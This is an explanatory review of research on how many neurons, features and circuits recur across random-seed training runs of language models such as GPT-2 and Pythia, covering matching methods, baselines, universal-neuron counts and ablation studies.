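# How many neurons, features and circuits recur across random seeds in language models

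## What changes between two training runs, and what it means for a part to recur

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, to improve the predictions. The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in this process. If researchers change the seed but keep the same architecture and training data, a second training run ends with different weights but usually about the same accuracy.

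Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by the workings of its parts, study whether two such runs also work the same way inside. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues conjectured that similar features and circuits form in many different networks, an idea now called the universality hypothesis. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if the hypothesis is largely true, a mechanism understood in one model will turn up in others, and the field could build a kind of periodic table of circuits. They add that if each run produces a different solution, detailed manual work on one model is worth much less, and researchers should put their effort into automated methods instead. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that a circuit from a model of disease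 data should not be treated as an explanation of the disease until researchers have found it consistently across several seeds.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position in the text. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

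Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones. These weights sum to one and make up the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

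The other components are the MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron), which work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. A neuron takes the normalised residual-stream vector x and computes a single number, its activation:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The weight vector w and the number b determine which inputs make the neuron respond. The nonlinearity σ in the models that Gurnee and colleagues study is GeLU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It maps strongly negative values of z to nearly zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. The neuron then adds a·u to the residual stream, where u is a second weight vector. A neuron can therefore be described by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on later computation. The medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 98,304 neurons.

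A model's neurons and attention heads are easy to list because the architecture defines them, but its features are harder to list. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in the model's activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so listing the neurons doesn't identify the features.

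A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations to estimate its features. The SAE maps an activation vector x to a much longer vector, f = ReLU(Ex + e), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and then approximates x as Df + d. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so the SAE has to rebuild each x from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. Each latent's column in D is a direction in the model's activations, and researchers treat the latent as an estimate of one feature. They choose the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty.

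A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out a task. For example, an induction head usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, and the two heads form a small circuit.

### Three different things called a seed

The seed in "across seeds" may refer to the starting weights, the order of the training data or an analysis tool. Most collections of repeated runs change the starting weights and the data order together. In the PolyPythias, a set of repeated runs of the Pythia models, the data seed changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) explain in *PolyPythias* that their training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so they prefer the term "batch composition".

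The PolyPythias release also separates the two sources of randomness at one size, 160 million parameters, with three runs that change only the data seed and three that change only the starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses these runs to track how much each domain of the training data contributes at each stage of training. The broad pattern is similar whichever seed changes. Data order may cause somewhat more variation than starting weights, but this is weak evidence about mechanisms because there are so few runs and the measure concerns the data, not the model's parts.

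An analysis tool's seed is separate from the language model's. If a researcher trains two SAEs with different seeds on the activations of one finished model, any mismatch between their dictionaries comes from the tool. Bali and colleagues warn that SAEs do not learn canonical concepts even when they reconstruct activations well. Training one SAE on each of two runs changes the model's seed and usually the SAE's seed too, so an experimenter needs a control to separate their effects.

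### Why parts cannot be compared by number

Suppose neuron 17 in layer 3 of one run responds to commas. There is no reason to expect neuron 17 in layer 3 of another run to do so, even if both runs have a comma neuron in that layer. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum. In matrix form the layer computes Uσ(Wx + b) + c, with one row of W and one column of U for each neuron. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Reordering the neurons then gives

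UPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) + c = UPᵀPσ(Wx + b) + c = Uσ(Wx + b) + c.

The first equality holds because σ acts on each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after σ gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, and all 4,096! orderings of them give the same function.

Attention heads within a layer also add their outputs together, so the same argument applies to them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary for this reason. Even a complete list of the head numbers in one model's circuit can therefore be useless for locating the circuit in another model. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which gives about 479 million equivalent orderings for each layer.

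The residual stream can be rotated as well as reordered without changing the model's outputs. Suppose a rotation R replaces every residual-stream vector x with Rx, every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, and every matrix U that writes to it with RU. A reading component then computes WRᵀRx, which is still Wx. (GPT-2's normalisation step treats coordinates individually, but one can first absorb that treatment into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a division by the vector's length, which rotation does not change.) Because the rotation changes every coordinate of the stream but not the outputs, coordinate 300 of one run has no natural counterpart in another. The same is true of any direction in the stream, including the direction of an SAE latent. Directions from two SAEs on the same model are directly comparable because the SAEs share a coordinate system. To compare latents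 from two separately trained models, researchers have to fit a rotation or another map between the streams first, or compare when the latents are active.

Rotating the neurons in an MLP layer changes what the layer computes, because of the nonlinearity. Suppose two neurons use the simpler ReLU in place of GeLU, and their inputs to it are (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise takes this to (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), and ReLU leaves it at (1, 1). The two orders give different results. The neurons therefore have preferred axes, which Gurnee and colleagues call a privileged basis, and it makes sense to ask whether an individual neuron recurs. To check that these axes matter, they include a baseline in which a random matrix mixes the second model's neurons before the comparison.

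Attention patterns are easier to compare across runs. Each pattern is a table of weights between token positions, and position 5 of a given text is the same position in every run. Bali and colleagues therefore compare heads by their attention patterns, although they still have to search for the head in one run that matches a head in another.

None of these symmetries changes the network's mechanism. Two runs that differed only by a permutation would be the same network with its neurons labeled differently, and a good matching procedure would match every neuron in one run to a neuron in the other. Counts of recurring parts are meant to measure how closely two networks correspond after differences in labeling are removed.

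### Four levels of sameness

Even with the labels sorted out, "the same" has several meanings. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four:

- Functional: two networks, or parts of them, give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Algorithmic: they reach those outputs by the same computational steps. Their example is whether transformers that learn to sort strings always learn the same sorting algorithm.
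- Representational: their internal activations contain the same information, such as the absolute position of a token in the text.
- Implementation: individual components, such as neurons or heads, do the same specialised job in both.

Two networks can be the same at one level and differ at another. For example, three tiny networks each have two neurons, n₁ and n₂. Each network receives two bits, x and y, and should output 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

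| Network | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | n₁ − 2n₂ |
| B | ReLU(1 − x − y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 − n₁ − n₂ |
| C | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | n₁ + n₂ |

All three networks give the right answer on all four possible inputs, so they are functionally the same. However, A and C use different algorithms. A counts the ones and cancels the count if it reaches two, whereas C subtracts each bit from the other. Their neurons also hold different information. A's neurons show how many bits were on but not which, while C's neurons show which bit was on if only one was, but don't distinguish two ones from two zeros.

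A and B are more alike. Both use the count, and a linear formula recovers it from the neurons of either (n₁ in A, 1 − n₁ + n₂ in B), so their representations match. Their implementations match only in part. The second neurons are identical, but n₁ in A grows with the count, while n₁ in B is active only when both bits are off. Whether A and B share an algorithm depends on how finely one describes the steps, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' remark that these notions are rarely all-or-nothing.

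The share of A's neurons that recur in B also depends on how one counts. Over the four inputs, n₁ in A has a correlation of 0.82 with n₂ in B. One of A's two neurons recurs at a threshold of 0.9, and both recur at 0.8 if two neurons may share a partner. If each neuron needs its own partner, only one recurs at 0.8. The similarity score, the pairing rule and the threshold together form the matching criterion, and a part recurs when another run contains a part that matches it under this criterion. Gurnee and colleagues work mainly at the implementation level. They report that 1–5% of neurons pass their threshold, and write that no principled cut-off exists.

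Trott uses different criteria. To call two components the same, he requires at minimum that both meet the same functional definition, wherever they are in the model. They may also correspond in position (the same layer or relative depth), in development (they appear at a similar point in training), in their relations to other components, or in the region of weight space they occupy. A claim about a mechanism may carry over to a new run on only some of these axes.

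Evidence of recurrence at one level can also be mistaken for evidence at another. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, for seven linguistic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and coreference. They concluded that the representations stay similar across seeds. Because each run had its own probes, this result shows that the same information is available to a similar degree in every run, but completely different neurons could carry it in each.

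### The collections of repeated runs

Training a language model even once is expensive, so most of the research on recurrence relies on a few public collections.

| Collection | Sizes | Runs | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CRFM GPT-2 | 124M and 355M parameters | 5 per size | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters | 10 per size | 154 per run, including the first and last |
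| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base (12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers) | 25 | 28 for each of 5 runs |

The ten GPT-2 runs, five at each of two sizes, come from Karamcheti and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Gurnee and colleagues used all ten and labelled the runs of each size a to e. The PolyPythias add nine new runs at each of five sizes to the original Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 runs of BERT that differ in starting weights and in the shuffling of the data. Unlike the GPT-2 and Pythia models, which predict the next token, BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides.

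All of these models are small by present standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that Madaan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ten times, but the checkpoints are not public. Researchers who need many runs train still smaller models. Bali and colleagues trained each of their two-, four- and eight-layer designs 50 times, but each of their 12-layer designs only five times.

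### How closely runs agree in what they predict

Internal differences between two runs are more puzzling when the runs behave alike, and by overall accuracy they behave very similarly. Among the fifty PolyPythias runs, van der Wal and colleagues found only two whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410M models (seeds 3 and 4) that had sudden spikes in training loss, so a comparison that includes either of them is partly a comparison of a normal run with one whose training went wrong.

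Two runs with equal accuracy can still answer many questions differently. If each answers 60% of questions correctly, there may be as few as 20% that both get right. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore compared individual multiple-choice answers using Cohen's κ, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Between runs with different seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 near training step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If both runs spread their answers evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means that they pick the same answer 62.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because all runs at first chose the same wrong default answer.

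In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the full next-token distributions of five PolyPythias seeds at each model size. They computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of text. The KL divergence between distributions p and q is the sum of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)) over every token s in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. They prefer it to a correlation of the models' scores because two models that rank words identically but differ in confidence can correlate almost perfectly.

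The similarity between runs rose and fell during training. For about 16 steps the runs stayed near their common starting point, a nearly uniform distribution. Up to about step 256 they became much more alike, as all of them learned how frequent each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, although every run was still getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did and finished about as far apart as they had begun. The runs began to reconverge as the models got better at using earlier context, which other researchers have tied to the formation of induction heads, but this measurement shows only that the timing coincided. The 410M sample included seed 3, one of the two damaged runs, which if anything would make the healthy runs of that size look less alike than they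 are.

Agreement also varied with the kind of token. The runs converged well on frequent words and on function words such as determiners and prepositions, but they ended further apart on rare tokens than they had started. Mechanisms for common grammatical patterns may therefore be more likely to recur than those for rare content words, although similar outputs do not prove similar mechanisms.

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the MultiBERTs (trained it further on a specific task) several times with different seeds, so they could compare models from the same pretraining run with models from different ones. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, pairs from the same run agreed on 93.6% of examples and pairs from different runs on 90.1%. On examples from HANS, a test set on which simple shortcuts lead to the wrong answer, the gap widened to 88.3% against 81.9%.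 Most of the disagreement between runs on HANS, 11.7 of 18.1 percentage points, was already present when only the fine-tuning seed changed. Even so, pretraining runs that looked interchangeable on familiar data varied in accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on these unfamiliar examples.

There is less evidence on larger models. For *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 conference abstract, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, four times the size of the largest PolyPythias. The variants differed in starting weights, data order or data subset. Their output distributions differed but became more similar over training, which agrees with the reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw in the larger Pythia models. The abstract gives no figures for the remaining gap and does not separate the effect of starting weights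 from that of the data.

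## Counting recurring neurons from their activations

A researcher can look for a neuron's counterpart in another training run by giving both networks the same inputs and checking which neurons activate on the same ones. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) developed this method for image classifiers in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks modelled on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, each from different starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy on the validation images. Within each layer, they correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in another. Correlation ignores scale, so two units can have a correlation of 1 even if one's activations are always twice as large as the other's.

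Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlates with most, so several units may share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and finds the set of pairs with the largest total correlation. The two methods agreed on the partner for most units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner often correlated much less strongly. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same subject. If one has six units for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

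The best correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Some units had an almost exact counterpart, while others seemed to exist in only one of the networks. Average agreement was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave results similar to correlation, with seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer staying the same.

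A correlation of 0.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The best match among several hundred candidates will usually correlate a little with any given unit, even if none has the same function.

### The procedure for language models

Gurnee and colleagues adapted this method to GPT-2, with a wider search and a baseline. They took run a of GPT-2 medium as the reference and looked for counterparts of its neurons in runs b, c, d and e. The procedure has five steps:

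1. Run all five models on the same 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, in stretches of 512 tokens, and record the neurons' activations. Leave out padding, newlines and the marker that opens each sequence.
2. Correlate each neuron in run a with every neuron in each of the other runs.
3. Keep the highest correlation in each of the four runs.
4. Mix the neurons in each layer of the other runs with a random matrix, and repeat the search on the mixtures.
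5. Subtract the second result from the first, and average the difference over the four runs.

The score in step 2 is the Pearson correlation. For neuron i in run a and neuron j in run m it is

ρ(i, j) = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the activation of neuron i at a token, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The search covers every layer, so a neuron in layer 3 could match one in layer 20. Each neuron has 98,304 candidates in each of the other runs, which makes about 9.7 billion correlations for every pair of runs. Storing all the activations would take too much space, so the program keeps running sums of the activations, their squares and their products, and computes the correlations at the end. Only positive correlations can produce a match, so a neuron that falls whenever its candidate rises doesn't count as the same neuron.

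For the baseline, let V be the table of activations for one layer of run m, with a row for each neuron. Multiplying V by a square matrix R of random numbers from a normal distribution gives RV, which has the same number of rows, each a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. With thousands of neurons, R acts approximately as a rotation. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, but no mixture has a special role in the network's computation. The best correlation between neuron i and any mixture therefore estimates what the search would find if individual neurons were arbitrary directions in their layer. Both searches choose from the same number of candidates, so neither has more chances of a lucky match.

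Gurnee and colleagues call the average difference the excess correlation:

ϱᵢ = average over m of [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

The first maximum runs over the neurons of run m, and the second, marked with a bar, runs over the mixtures. They label a neuron universal if its excess correlation is greater than 0.5.

As an invented example, suppose a neuron in run a responds to years. On a text of five tokens, of which the third and fifth are years, its activations are (0, 0, 3, 0, 2). The activations of a candidate in run b are (0, 1, 2, 0, 2). Both have a mean of 1, so the deviations from the mean are (−1, −1, 2, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1, −1, 1). The products of the deviations sum to 5, and the squared deviations sum to 8 and 4. The correlation is 5/√(8 × 4), or about 0.88. Suppose that over the full 100 million tokens this candidate is still the best one in run b, with the same correlation,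 and that the other searches give these results:

| Run | Best neuron | Best random mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| d | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| e | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The average excess correlation is 0.57, so the neuron is universal. If its best match in run e had a correlation of only 0.50, the average excess would be 0.505 and the neuron would still pass, although run e has at most a rough counterpart. If that correlation were 0.40, the average excess would drop to 0.48 and the neuron would fail despite good matches in the other three runs.

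The subtraction also limits which neurons can pass. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a neuron whose baseline is 0.5 or more will fail even if every other run contains a perfect copy of it. This probably favours rarely active neurons. A random mixture of 4,096 neurons can correlate strongly with activity that much of the layer shares, but it will seldom do so with a single neuron that responds to a handful of words. Neurons that are active on most tokens may therefore have higher baselines.

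### How many neurons pass

Gurnee and colleagues report the percentage of neurons that are universal in three models, using run a as the reference each time. The counts below for the two smaller models are calculated from those percentages.

| Model | Neurons | Universal | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |

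The figures for GPT-2 medium don't quite agree, because 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%. The discrepancy appears in both the preprint and the published journal article, but it is only about 44 neurons and doesn't affect any conclusion.

The higher share in GPT-2 small is harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, and note that another group found fewer easily explained neurons in larger models. But GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and GPT-2 small's share is more than three times as high, so something other than size must matter in that comparison. The two models differ in their training text and in how they encode position, and the GPT-2 models were trained with dropout (randomly switching off some values during training) while Pythia was not. GPT-2 small also contains more neurons with similar weights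 than the other two models do, which gives each neuron more chances of a good match.

The journal article leaves the effect of model size on recurrence as an open question, to be settled by training larger models from several seeds. Comparing the neurons of larger models also takes much more computation, since ten times as many neurons means a hundred times as many pairs. Gurnee and colleagues propose reducing this computation by comparing only neighbouring layers.

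That shortcut relies on another of their results. For each layer of run a, they recorded which layers of the other runs contained its neurons' best matches, and these tended to be at a similar depth. The search covered every layer, so this is evidence that even neurons below the threshold tend to have their closest matches at the same stage of processing. It doesn't show that the matched neurons have the same function.

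The correlation between a neuron and its best match was also similar from run to run. Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best match in every run and subtracted the lowest of these correlations from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 among the universal ones. Neurons like the invented one, with three good matches and one poor one, therefore seem uncommon. A low score usually means the neuron has no close counterpart in any of the four runs, and adding a few more runs would probably not change the count much.

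It is less clear what a share of 1–5% implies about neurons in general. In the preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took it as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour. They dropped that sentence from the journal article and wrote only that 1–5% of neurons pass a certain threshold. The more cautious wording fits the measurement better, because a neuron with an excess correlation of 0.45 counts as a failure even though it may have a recognisable counterpart in every run. A feature can also recur when no individual neuron does, if each run spreads it over several neurons in a different way. Li and colleagues saw something like this in their image classifiers, where groups of units in different networks covered the same small subspace although the individual units did not correspond.

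### What distinguishes the universal neurons

Universal neurons differ from the others in their layer in ways that the matching procedure didn't directly select for. Gurnee and colleagues compared each one only with neurons in the same layer, so that differences between layers would not distort the result. Universal neurons usually have large weights. The models were trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Universal neurons also tend to have a strongly negative bias b, which keeps them inactive on most tokens.

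The inputs that universal neurons receive before the nonlinearity also have an unusual distribution, with high skew (it is lopsided) and high kurtosis (rare extreme values account for much of its variation). A typical universal neuron receives a negative input most of the time and occasionally a very large positive one. For the remaining neurons, skew is close to 0 and kurtosis close to 3, as in a normal distribution. Some neurons are active on almost every token. Nearly all of these have input and output weights that point in almost opposite directions, so each one subtracts part of the signal that activates it. They are mostly in the first quarter of the network, and few of them are universal.

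A neuron that rarely activates is likely to be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one specific property. Gurnee and colleagues had expected universal neurons to be monosemantic for two reasons. First, experiments on toy models by Elhage and colleagues had shown that the features that matter most for the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) tend to get their own neurons. The same features should matter in every run, since all the runs learn from the same data. Second, if there are 1,000 features and each neuron responds to one, another run can easily contain a neuron for the same feature. But if each neuron responds to three unrelated features, there are about 166 million possible sets, and two runs are very unlikely to form the same one.

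The statistics match this expectation, although the way the score works may explain part of the match. A random mixture rarely tracks a sparse neuron, so sparse neurons may pass more easily than dense ones that recur equally well.

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token with 1 or 0, for example according to whether the token contains a digit. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation v that the label y explains:

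1 − [(1 − β)σ²(v | y = 0) + βσ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

where β is the fraction of tokens with label 1. For the invented year neuron, with activations (0, 0, 3, 0, 2), the total variance is 1.6. It is 0 among the three ordinary tokens and 0.25 among the two years. The label "is a year" therefore explains 1 − (0.4 × 0.25)/1.6, or about 94% of the variance.

The tests and the manual inspection produced these families:

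| Family | What activates the neuron | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token's absolute position in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular region |
| Semantic | A topic or setting, such as places in Canada or text not in English | Not stated |

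Unigram neurons are the most common. Some of them respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron of this kind. The model already has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, but Gurnee and colleagues conclude that these vectors don't hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that the early neurons extend them. Semantic neurons are the hardest to catalogue, since there is no simple automatic test for most topics. Gurnee and colleagues expect that their taxonomy leaves out many interpretable neurons.

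Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same run. GPT-2 medium has 105 that respond to the beginning of a sequence, and several neurons may respond to the same common word. The procedure in effect uses semi-matching, so a group of near-duplicates in run a can all pass by matching a single neuron in run b. The 1,253 universal neurons therefore have fewer than 1,253 distinct functions, and the count doesn't show whether each run has the same number of neurons for a given function.

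Gurnee and colleagues consider several explanations for the duplicates. Weight decay penalises one neuron with large weights more than two neurons with smaller weights that together produce the same output. Some duplicates could be left over from an earlier stage of training or caused by dropout. Neurons that look the same on common inputs might also respond to different rare ones. Or each might estimate the same feature with its own errors, and combining them would give the model a better estimate. When they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few exact copies, which favours the last two explanations. If the duplicates do differ on rare inputs, a correlation over all tokens may hide the same kind of difference between a neuron and its counterpart in another run, because common inputs contribute most to the score.

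### Patterns in the weights

A neuron's activations describe what it responds to, and its output weights describe the effect of that response. Gurnee and colleagues found a regularity in the output weights that doesn't depend on matching individual neurons.

The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W, called the unembedding, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. If we ignore the later layers and the final normalisation, a neuron that adds a·u to the stream changes the token scores by a·Wu. The vector Wu has one entry for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Every run uses the same vocabulary, so these entries can be compared directly across runs. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change them, because the rotation cancels out in the product Wu.

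The shape of this vector separates three kinds of neuron. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens and leave the rest almost unchanged. One prediction neuron in run a raises the scores of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower the scores of the rest. The vectors of prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis, because a few tokens account for most of the effect, but the skew is positive for prediction and negative for suppression. The vector of a partition neuron has a large variance instead.

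In later layers, nearly all the universal neurons belong to one of these types. But the calculation doesn't require matching a neuron to one in another run, so Gurnee and colleagues could apply it to every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium runs, including the roughly 98% that are not universal. In each run, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, gave largely the same result. The Pythia comparison includes much larger models than the neuron counts do, but it compares models of different sizes, not repeated runs of one model.

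The arrangement of neuron types by depth recurs here. This is a weaker kind of recurrence than a match between individual neurons, because two runs could share the arrangement even if the late suppression neurons mainly suppressed years in one and punctuation in the other. But it involves far more of the network, and a count of matching neurons would miss it almost entirely.

Suppression neurons are more active when the next token actually belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. Several prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens could then combine to give a more accurate estimate than any one of them.

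For other roles, the evidence comes from fewer runs. An entropy neuron changes how confident the model is, with little effect on which tokens it prefers. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, with very large output weights but the smallest variation in direct effect on the token scores of any neuron in the model. Its output makes the residual-stream vector longer. The final normalisation divides by that length, so all the scores shrink towards each other and the probabilities become more even. They confirmed this by fixing the neuron's activation at different values and comparing the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. They did this in only one run of each size, run a of GPT-2 medium and run a of GPT-2 small. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, reports entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia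 and other models. This makes it more plausible that training regularly produces such neurons, but it doesn't measure how often they appear when only the seed changes.

The same caution applies to neurons that switch off attention heads by directing the heads' attention to the first token, where there is usually little to copy. The main experiments on these neurons used only one of the five GPT-2 medium runs, labelled "a". Only the arrangement of prediction and suppression neurons has support from all five runs, although the title of that part of the article refers to universal functional roles.

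### Universality during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, asked when universal neurons appear and whether they last. They used the five GPT-2 small runs at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They measured correlations on five million tokens and subtracted the same kind of baseline. These are the percentages of universal neurons that they found at three thresholds:

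| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share rises through training at every threshold, mostly before 200,000 steps. The first checkpoint already has more than four fifths of the universal neurons present at the third, so most of them formed during the first quarter of training. The study has no earlier checkpoints to show when in that quarter they formed, but the Stanford collection includes many more checkpoints, so a finer measurement is possible.

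The 5.71% at a threshold of 0.5 is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues report for the same five models. One reason may be how the two studies combine the runs. Nandan and colleagues apply the threshold to each pair of runs separately, which gives four sets of universal neurons for reference run a, and then average the percentages. Gurnee and colleagues average the excess correlation over the four runs and then apply the threshold once. If the invented year neuron has a best match of 0.40 in run e, it passes in three of the four pairs under the first rule but fails under the second. If the match in run e is 0.50, it still passes in three pairs under the first rule but counts in full under the second.

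The two rules can therefore differ in either direction for a single neuron. Over the whole network, judging pairs separately should give a somewhat higher share of recurring neurons. More neurons have correlations just below 0.5 than just above it, so chance variation between pairs will push more neurons above the threshold than below it. The effect may be modest, because the correlations varied little between runs in GPT-2 medium.

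The studies also used different texts, and the later one used a twentieth as many tokens, which makes the correlations of rarely active neurons less reliable. Training time is a less likely explanation because Gurnee and colleagues studied the finished models, so the share would have to fall in the last quarter of training after rising until then. Measuring how much each of these choices contributes would require changing them one at a time.

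Nandan and colleagues measured persistence as the proportion of neurons universal at one checkpoint that were still universal at a later one. Persistence was above 80% overall and consistently above 90% in the last two layers, 10 and 11. Layers 3 to 5 were less stable. Persistence from 100,000 to 300,000 steps was slightly lower than over the shorter intervals.

These rates are far above the roughly 5% expected if each checkpoint's universal neurons were a fresh random selection, but that baseline is easy to exceed. A neuron at 200,000 steps developed from the same neuron at 100,000 steps and usually has similar weights, so most of its properties should carry over, whether or not other runs share them. It would be more informative to test whether the activations of non-universal neurons drift more over the same interval. Some neurons will also have lost the universal label because they fell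 from just above the threshold to just below it, with no real change in what they do.

### Removing universal neurons

A high correlation doesn't establish that a neuron affects the model's predictions. To test for an effect, Nandan and colleagues ablated all the universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then measured the increase in loss and the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Both were substantial. When they ablated non-universal neurons instead, the change was minimal at every checkpoint and in every model. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of the algorithm the model has learned.

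The result depends on the control group, which the paper describes as all the non-universal neurons. At 300,000 steps, that would be about 94% of the network's neurons, more than 16 times as many as in the universal group. If this is literally true, GPT-2 small predicts almost as well with nearly all of its MLP neurons ablated, which is hard to believe. The control may have been a smaller sample, but the paper doesn't mention one, or any matching by number, layer or activity.

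In a second set of ablations, Nandan and colleagues removed the universal neurons from one layer at a time and compared the effect with removing the non-universal neurons from the same layer. Removing the universal neurons again had the larger effect, so the overall difference isn't simply due to their being in more sensitive layers. Removing them from the first layer did by far the most damage. That would make sense if many are unigram neurons, which help to identify the current token, since every later layer would then work from poorer information.

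The comparison within layers still doesn't control for activity or weight size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in GPT-2 have larger weights than their neighbours. A neuron that writes more strongly to the residual stream will usually change the output more when it is removed, even if no other run has a similar neuron. A fairer control would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer that adds about as much to the stream on average. Near-duplicates also complicate the comparison, because removing every universal neuron at once removes copies that could have compensated for one another. Gurnee and colleagues warn that ablating a single neuron can make it look less important than it is, because the remaining copies can compensate for it.

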